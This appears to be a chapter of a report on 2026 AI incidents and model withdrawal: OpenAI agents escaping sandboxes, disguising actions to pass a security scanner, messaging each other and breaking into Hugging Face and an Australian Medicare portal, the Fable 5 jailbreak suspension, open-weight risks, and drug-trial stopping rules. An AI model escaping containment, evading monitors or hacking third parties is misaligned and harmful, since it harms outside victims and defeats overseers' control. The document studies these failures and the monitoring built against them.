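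In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out, found one, and posted its result.

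OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive world-record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The post did no damage and gave the other entrants a better training method. If the model had posted private data or a working cyberattack, closing the submission would have been just as ineffective at stopping others from using it.

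In another task, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then disguised the attempt to get it past the scanner, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard that approves or blocks one action at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. Anthropic's filters had the same difficulty when the spies split their attacks into small tasks, though OpenAI's case involved no attacker.

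OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff built new evaluations from the failures they had seen and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which it had been bad at. They built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. They also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

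To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, and this did no harm only because the command happened to time out.

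The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. Success suggests that they can catch the same failures again, but is weaker evidence that they can catch new kinds. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that a replayed model may not attempt the same thing twice. Later use provides better evidence. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

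OpenAI said the episode supported iterative deployment. It argued that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so companies need a limited stage that they can watch and pause. The day it published this argument, its security staff traced a break-in at another company to OpenAI's models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break software and retrieve a hidden answer. The most active model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less active.

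OpenAI had intended to keep most of the agents apart from one another and off the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to exchange messages, share their discoveries and get online. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents searched other organisations' systems for the answers and broke into Hugging Face to get them.

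Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. Their written reasoning shows they expected the grader to also check how they had obtained it, so they went on. OpenAI's grader did not check this, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. They also took control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another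 cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The first warning came on 26 May, when agents first reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity before the end of the month. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out a shared service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The people in charge of that response did not know what the internal team had seen, just as Gupta's complaint about the Bing chatbot in India did not reach the people who needed it. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

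Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its first announcement, two days later, stressed correctly that its own security team had discovered the activity. However, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with that account.

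Much of this was avoidable. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, including those it had just built for the long-running model, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That justified weakening refusals but not leaving out monitoring, since a monitor that alerts staff when a model leaves its sandbox does not lower the model's score on the tasks inside. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

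OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This is reassuring about the public product, but it also means the internal test was far more dangerous than releasing the same models would have been.

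### The Medicare portal

The second break-in happened on 19 June 2026, while an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as requested. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

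The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

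The delay was much longer than in the Hugging Face case. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after finding it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

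| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents were doing | A test of hacking ability | Research on medical spending |
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the owner | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Longest time from break-in to notice | 10 days | 83 days |

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government's nine days contributed to the delay, but OpenAI was responsible for most of it. The agency did not know about the flaw until 10 September, so it could not repair it before then, and an attacker could have found it in the meantime.

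OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A company training agents can therefore do more runs before release than its product has users, so even a very rare failure may happen several times before anyone outside the company has access.

### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, which it released in September, might be critically capable at cyberattacks.

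OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research computers, so that a single breach should no longer let a model reach the internet or other internal networks. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use.

The new monitoring system uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing power but examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under these targets, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first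 detection. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which may explain why it had not monitored everything before.

On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

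OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones. Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes, but containment had not improved as much. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) described the upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident as insufficient. A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would make training itself subject to a launch gate, a condition that a model must meet before it moves to the next stage.

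The November statement turns these repairs into a general scheme with separate stages for research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff in their ordinary work) and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It concedes that a more capable model might still break through, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) points out.

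The statement also describes a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop too. A better shutdown mechanism would have ended the September run more than two hours earlier if the delay came from a failure of the existing one, but not if people spent those hours deciding what to do. OpenAI has partly addressed slow decisions as well, because work now stops automatically when monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

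These protections change when staff start using a model in their daily work. The model can then reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source code, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. It could hardly isolate the model, because this stage is meant to show how the model behaves in real work.

### Two readings of the same year

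OpenAI argues that limiting access at first exposed the faults before more people could use the models. Its best evidence is the long-running model. Staff saw behaviour that their evaluations had missed, stopped using the model, and improved the safeguards before restoring access to a limited group. If OpenAI had released the model publicly from the start, the same behaviour would have occurred with far more people using it. OpenAI deactivated the prototype most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and never released it to the public. The break-in also led to monitoring that detected the September escape within minutes.

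A critic can reply that the test harmed outsiders who knew nothing about it. Hugging Face's staff had to detect the intrusion, contain it and rebuild their machines, while OpenAI's team had seen warning signs in May. The Australian agency had an open flaw for 83 days before OpenAI mentioned it. In an earlier case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. In these cases a limited stage did not prevent harm to others, and the people harmed did not always learn of it from OpenAI.

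It also matters whether the harm revealed something that nobody could have known beforehand. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the incidents happened because controls were missing and models had improved faster than the company expected. This explanation is credible, but in giving it Chen conceded much of the critics' argument. In one of the six newly disclosed incidents, models had uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October 2025 and again in January 2026. These uploads happened months before July, though OpenAI may not have noticed them at the time.

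In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, even though an OpenAI model had caused the breach. He also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. His company depends on open sharing, so he had reason to hold that view, but the dates of the Medicare case support it. OpenAI has since set targets for public disclosure of six business days for cases that are ready and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties, in which somebody outside the company may need to act, go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin report no target.

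OpenAI's reading is convincing for the long-running model, apart from the result that reached GitHub. It is much weaker for the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, where OpenAI had limited who could use the models but had not effectively limited what the models could reach. An agent puts at risk everyone whose systems it can get into, however few employees are using it. Training without an internet connection is a sensible response, and it weakens the critics' case against future research runs. Their objection still applies to internal deployment, where the model has internet access by design and outsiders depend on OpenAI's monitors to detect problems in time.

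## What can be withdrawn after release

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research model within 35 seconds, and a developer can take a public model off its own servers within hours. That is usually enough for a feed ranking, but a model with hazardous capabilities can leave behind things that keep doing harm after the developer withdraws it. The fourth assumption, that harm ends when the company reverts the change, therefore holds only if the release has left no such things behind.

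### What a release leaves behind

| What the release puts into the world | Example | What withdrawing the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, where people use a model on the developer's servers | Claude Fable 5 | Ends new use within hours |
| Downloadable weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nothing about the copies people already have |
| Information | The training result that OpenAI's long-running model posted on GitHub | Stops new disclosures, but people still know the old ones |
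| Actions already taken | The break-in at Hugging Face | Stops further actions, but the victim has to repair the damage |
| Effects on people | A user who came to depend on GPT-4o | Ends the contact, but not what the contact did, and the loss may hurt too |

Some of these effects can be repaired. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials, though at its own expense. But once someone steals a patient's records, the loss of privacy can't be undone.

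Most of the harm from a release can come after the model is withdrawn. As an invented example, suppose a model gives attackers one new way to break into some widely used program each day it is online, and they use each method for one break-in a week. Suppose also that each method works for 59 days, the average time from report to publication for a Mythos Preview flaw. If the developer withdraws the model after three days, there will be about 25 break-ins (3 × 59/7), fewer than one of them before the withdrawal. Withdrawing it then is still right, because a month online would lead to ten times as many, but the developer would have to act with almost no evidence of harm.

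A hosted model's abilities can also become impossible to withdraw if another developer trains on its outputs and releases the resulting weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, some of Fable's abilities are now in weights that nobody can recall, even though Anthropic could switch off Fable itself. The cyber abilities seem to have transferred least, since K3 was far behind the American models at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if Fable's classifiers had blocked most of the relevant answers, but it does not prove the accusation.

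### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US government letter on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

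According to Anthropic, the letter did not give specific details of the national security concern. Public knowledge of it comes mostly from officials and leaks. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

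These worries call for different remedies. A jailbreak is a problem whoever uses it, and an export control does not stop American criminals from using one. As written, the order would have left Fable 5 available to every US citizen, with the bypass still working. Anthropic stopped the bypass by shutting the model down completely, which it did only because it could not tell which users the order covered.

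The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the government's request seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call included only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both sources are anonymous and have obvious interests, and nothing published shows which account is correct. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

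Accounts differ on how dangerous the bypass was. Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things suggests the bypass was less dangerous. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could match the one piece of exploit code that Fable 5 had written.

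Anthropic has the stronger case. It named the models it had tested, while the officials published no evidence for their version. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong. Still, someone will probably find another bypass.

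On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier on 1 July, after 19 days offline. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

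Hosted withdrawal worked well in this episode. Anthropic ended new use within hours. Because it keeps traffic on these models for 30 days, it still had the launch-day records when Fable 5 returned and could search them for earlier uses of the technique. If staff had found a real attack, they could have warned the victim but not taken back the attacker's code.

It is less clear that the suspension made anyone safer. If weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, an attacker could have used one of them during those 19 days. The suspension would have been much more useful against a broad bypass that exposed abilities no other model had. Nobody had found such a bypass, but the government may not have known that on 12 June.

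### How bad is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble was that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
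| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the level, for instance if a fix will take a long time, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0, however easy or well known it is.

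By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the suspension gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so it would be level 0, the lowest rating on the scale. Anthropic drafted the scale after losing its best model for 19 days, which is a reason to be skeptical of that rating. Still, capability gain is a sensible thing to measure, and outsiders can check it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. The score depends on what is already available as well as on what the model does, so other companies' published weights can lower it. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a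 hosted model scores little or nothing. This correctly measures what one more jailbreak adds, but it also lets a developer cite other companies' irreversible releases as a reason not to withdraw its own model.

### What withdrawal costs

Fable 5 had been out for three days when Anthropic suspended access, but other companies had already built it into their products. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and the coding tool GitHub Copilot lost access at the same moment, and that sessions already running began to fail. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to look for every internal tool that might call the models, directly or indirectly. It warns that even switching to another Claude model might require checks against a customer's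 contracts, data rules and validation procedures.

Withdrawing Mythos 5 harmed security because it left its users, who were defenders, without the model for two weeks. Many of them had been looking for flaws in software that other people depend on. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. A government that withdraws a model to protect its own security can therefore weaken the security of others and give them a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw.

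Withdrawing a model can also upset people who rely on it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI thought it was giving people something better, and had not withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons. Many users were furious. Some had built their working habits around the old model, and others had come to treat it as a friend or partner and described its removal as a bereavement. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

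Four months earlier, when OpenAI rolled back the flattering April update, hardly anyone had wanted to keep it. That update had been out for less than a week, whereas GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT for about 15 months. A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people have had to arrange their lives or their software around it. Evidence of slow or rare harms also takes time to arrive, so a developer may not learn that it should withdraw a model until doing so has become difficult.

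OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people, and they probably included those most attached to the model.

### Twelve days before the weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces it as Moonshot's most capable open-weight model, but at first it was available only through Moonshot's own apps and API. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised to release the weights by 4 November. The weights became public that day.

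Most of the safeguards on Fable 5 would be useless for a model whose weights are public. A classifier on the developer's servers protects nobody when an attacker runs the model elsewhere, and the developer cannot read the attacker's requests or close their account. Only changes to the model itself still apply. Moonshot made such a change to Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

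Moonshot deserves credit for the cut and for being open about it, which Maier found unusual in a launch post. The previous model, K3, had scored 33 percent. Without the cut, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than K3, and the cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The freely downloadable model that Moonshot released was still more than twice as successful on the test as K3.

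The cut may matter even less to an attacker who can retry. The cut model fails 19 percent of the tasks on the test. If its attempts were independent, it would fail a task twice in a row only 3.6 percent of the time, so two attempts with the cut model would do better than one with the original. The real advantage of retrying is smaller, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Someone with the weights can also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed. The Middlebury team did something similar when they trained GPT-2 to write propaganda.

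During the 12 days of hosted use, Moonshot could have found and fixed ordinary faults, such as crashes, bad advice, or a tendency to delete people's files, before releasing the weights. It could also have seen whether anyone was using the hosted model for attacks. By the rule of three, a million users without a serious attack would rule out a rate above three in a million, but only among people willing to let Moonshot see what they were doing. An attacker who had read the announcement had good reason to wait until 4 November and work unobserved.

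Outsiders could not test how easily someone might restore the missing skills during the hosted stage, because doing so requires the weights. Maier wrote that nobody outside the company could check its benchmark figures until it released the weights. That seems slightly too strong, since people could run tests through the API, but they could not compare the results with those of the version before the skills were removed. Twelve days is also too short for defenders to make much use of a warning.

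The 12 days still gave Moonshot a last chance to withhold the weights if hosted use revealed something alarming. But the company had already announced the release date. Because the release could not be undone, it would have been better for Moonshot to name the tests that the model had to pass first, including an attempt by outsiders to train the hacking skills back in.

Before this release, the UK's AI Security Institute warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models. The Decoder reports that the institute had estimated open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that holds, withdrawing a hosted model only delays an attacker's access to its abilities by months, which is still valuable if defenders use the time.

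### Deaths and lawsuits

Withdrawing a model does the least for people it has already harmed. Courts are now considering whether chatbots have caused such harm, and most of what follows is allegation.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April at age 16. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that GPT-4o became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

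That same month, seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California. Four concerned suicides, and the other three came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown. In January 2026, Google and another chatbot company, Character.AI, agreed to settle several cases that families had brought over harm to teenagers. At the start of 2026, no court had found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths, and *Raine* had not gone to trial.

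If the Raines' account is correct, a rollback in May 2025 would have protected other teenagers but would not have helped their son. Keeping a model and removing it can both harm users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August and restored it within days because users were grieving for it, and the Raines filed their complaint about the same model on 26 August. Some of the people who protested may have been relying on the model in a way that was bad for them, but losing it overnight could have been bad for them too. A gradual withdrawal, with notice and someone to turn to, is probably safer for such users than a sudden one or none.

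### Planning for withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer should do when a released model proves dangerous. It describes five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how much people can use the model, removing or filtering certain abilities, forbidding high-stakes applications, and, last, shutting the model down. Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing chats was a correction milder than a shutdown.

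1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides in advance which findings will trigger a correction and who may order one, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who would be in danger if the service stopped.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch how people use the model, take reports from outsiders, sort real incidents from false alarms and pass the serious ones up to someone who can act.
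3. **Execution.** Staff contain the incident, move critical customers to their fallbacks and repair the cause.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring the model, and finds out why earlier checks missed the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of the harm, from remediation, which repairs the cause. Their example is a user who gets a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model. Closing the account may be enough if the design has not spread. If the user has already circulated it, containment has failed for that design, but restricting access can still stop other users from getting similar ones. They would have software block some outputs automatically, because human review would come too late.

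The Fable 5 case followed much of this plan. An outside company reported the problem, Anthropic repaired the classifier, and government researchers tested the result before the model returned. Opus 4.8 was available as a fallback because it already answered the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. The plan was mainly missing preparation. Nobody had agreed how serious a bypass had to be before the model was withdrawn, which the severity scale is meant to settle. There was also no list of approved users who could keep their access in an emergency, a measure O'Brien and colleagues recommend. The government in effect drew up such a list for Mythos 5 two weeks later. It included the organisations' foreign employees, which removed the need to check everyone's nationality.

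OpenAI had a fallback for GPT-4o that was better than the original by most technical measures. The plan is less useful here because its fallbacks are meant to keep a service running, whereas many of the protesters wanted a particular personality. O'Brien and colleagues did foresee that withdrawal would become harder as people came to depend on models. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either.

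If the allegations in *Raine* are true, the monitoring system detected the danger, but this triggered no intervention. Intervening for that one user, such as by ending the conversation or alerting a person trained to help, would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing GPT-4o from everyone, and could have come in time.

Competition also discourages withdrawal, because a company that withdraws a model loses customers to rivals that do not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. Anthropic was less exposed to this risk in June because OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. That was luck more than planning, and it did not reduce competition from developers abroad.

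The plan states at the outset that it does not cover published weights, but an appendix suggests a partial substitute. Large models need a lot of hardware, and most people rent it. K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A cloud company could check who is renting that much computing power and cut off a customer who uses it for attacks, but it could not stop a state or criminal group with its own machines.

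## Consent and stopping rules in medical trials and in model releases

Drug developers, like software companies, start with a few people and widen access as results come in. But they plan each stage assuming it could cause serious, possibly irreversible injury.

### From the first dose to general use

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. In phase 1, researchers give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn what doses people tolerate. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works in patients, and in phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. After approval, the manufacturer and health authorities keep watching for side effects that the trials were too small to find.

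Participants in medical trials give informed consent after researchers explain the trial and its known risks, and they may leave at any time. An ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand. Many large trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who examine the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

Researchers write a trial's stopping rules before anyone takes the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* sets minimum rules for trials in healthy volunteers. Dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction, such as a life-threatening one, that the drug may have caused, or if two people in the same group have severe but less dangerous reactions.

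In a medical trial, staff may not dose the next group until they have treated the previous one and reviewed its data. The trial's written plan can let them extend the review, but they need a formal amendment to shorten it. LinkedIn's software, by contrast, recommended by default expanding a release to more users after seven days without a conclusive result.

### Ten minutes between doses

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Six got the drug and two got a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart. Five of the six men on the drug developed a severe headache, typically after an hour. Within 90 minutes all six had inflammation throughout the body, and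 after 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but *Living in LALA land* notes that some suffered permanent injury. Experiments in mice and monkeys had not revealed the danger.

The ten-minute gap between doses gave almost no protection. If the first man got the drug and his headache began after an hour, staff had already treated six of the eight volunteers and were due to start on the seventh. If a new person gets the drug every *g* minutes and the harm takes *T* minutes to show, about *T*/*g* people have had it before anyone can know. A headache might not have stopped the trial, and the men's blood pressure fell only after about four hours. Even with an hour between doses, four people would have received the drug before that first clear warning.

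CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group afterwards recommended giving the first dose in such trials to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else. The current version of the European Medicines Agency's guideline, first published in 2007, applies this approach to every new group. How long to wait depends on how the drug acts and how much is uncertain. In *First-in-human study on the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of single escalating doses*, for example, researchers dosed two people and watched them for 72 hours before enrolling the rest of the group.

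AI developers have often widened access before harm could become apparent. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, went from its first users to everyone in about a day, but staff needed about three days to see that the model was misbehaving. GPT-6 Astra reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers one day after the first organisations got it. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and up to 54 days to notice the one at the Medicare portal, even though it had records of their actions.

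Better monitoring shortens how long a developer needs to wait. OpenAI's newer monitors, for example, raised an alert within 15 minutes of the September escape. But monitoring can't shorten the wait for harm that happens outside what it covers. An attacker who uses a model to steal passwords on the first day may not use the passwords until months later.

The agency revised its guideline after a healthy volunteer died in a 2016 trial of a different drug in Rennes, France. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* points out that the death came in the repeated-dose part of the trial, when a drug can build up in the body. Single doses had not exposed the danger. OpenAI's long-running model similarly got out of its sandbox only after an hour of trying. A stage of short conversations therefore gives little evidence about what an agent will do on a long task.

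### A rare complication and a trial of 70,000 infants

In August 1998, the United States approved RotaShield, its first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By July 1999, doctors and others had reported intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself, in 15 vaccinated infants. *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, records that the agency advised doctors and parents to postpone using the vaccine, although it did not yet know whether the vaccine was the cause. Two investigations then found that it was, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

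CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants. In 27 earlier trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, the complication was more common among vaccinated infants (5 of 10,054) than among those on placebo (1 of 4,633), but the difference could easily have been chance. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself. At the rate CDC later estimated, the vaccine would have caused about one case among them, with a 25 to 50 percent chance of causing none.

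The hint was still useful, because the manufacturer listed intussusception in the package insert as a possible side effect and the authorities encouraged doctors to report problems. Parents could report them too. Microsoft seems to have had no comparable system for acting on complaints during the Bing chatbot's trial in India.

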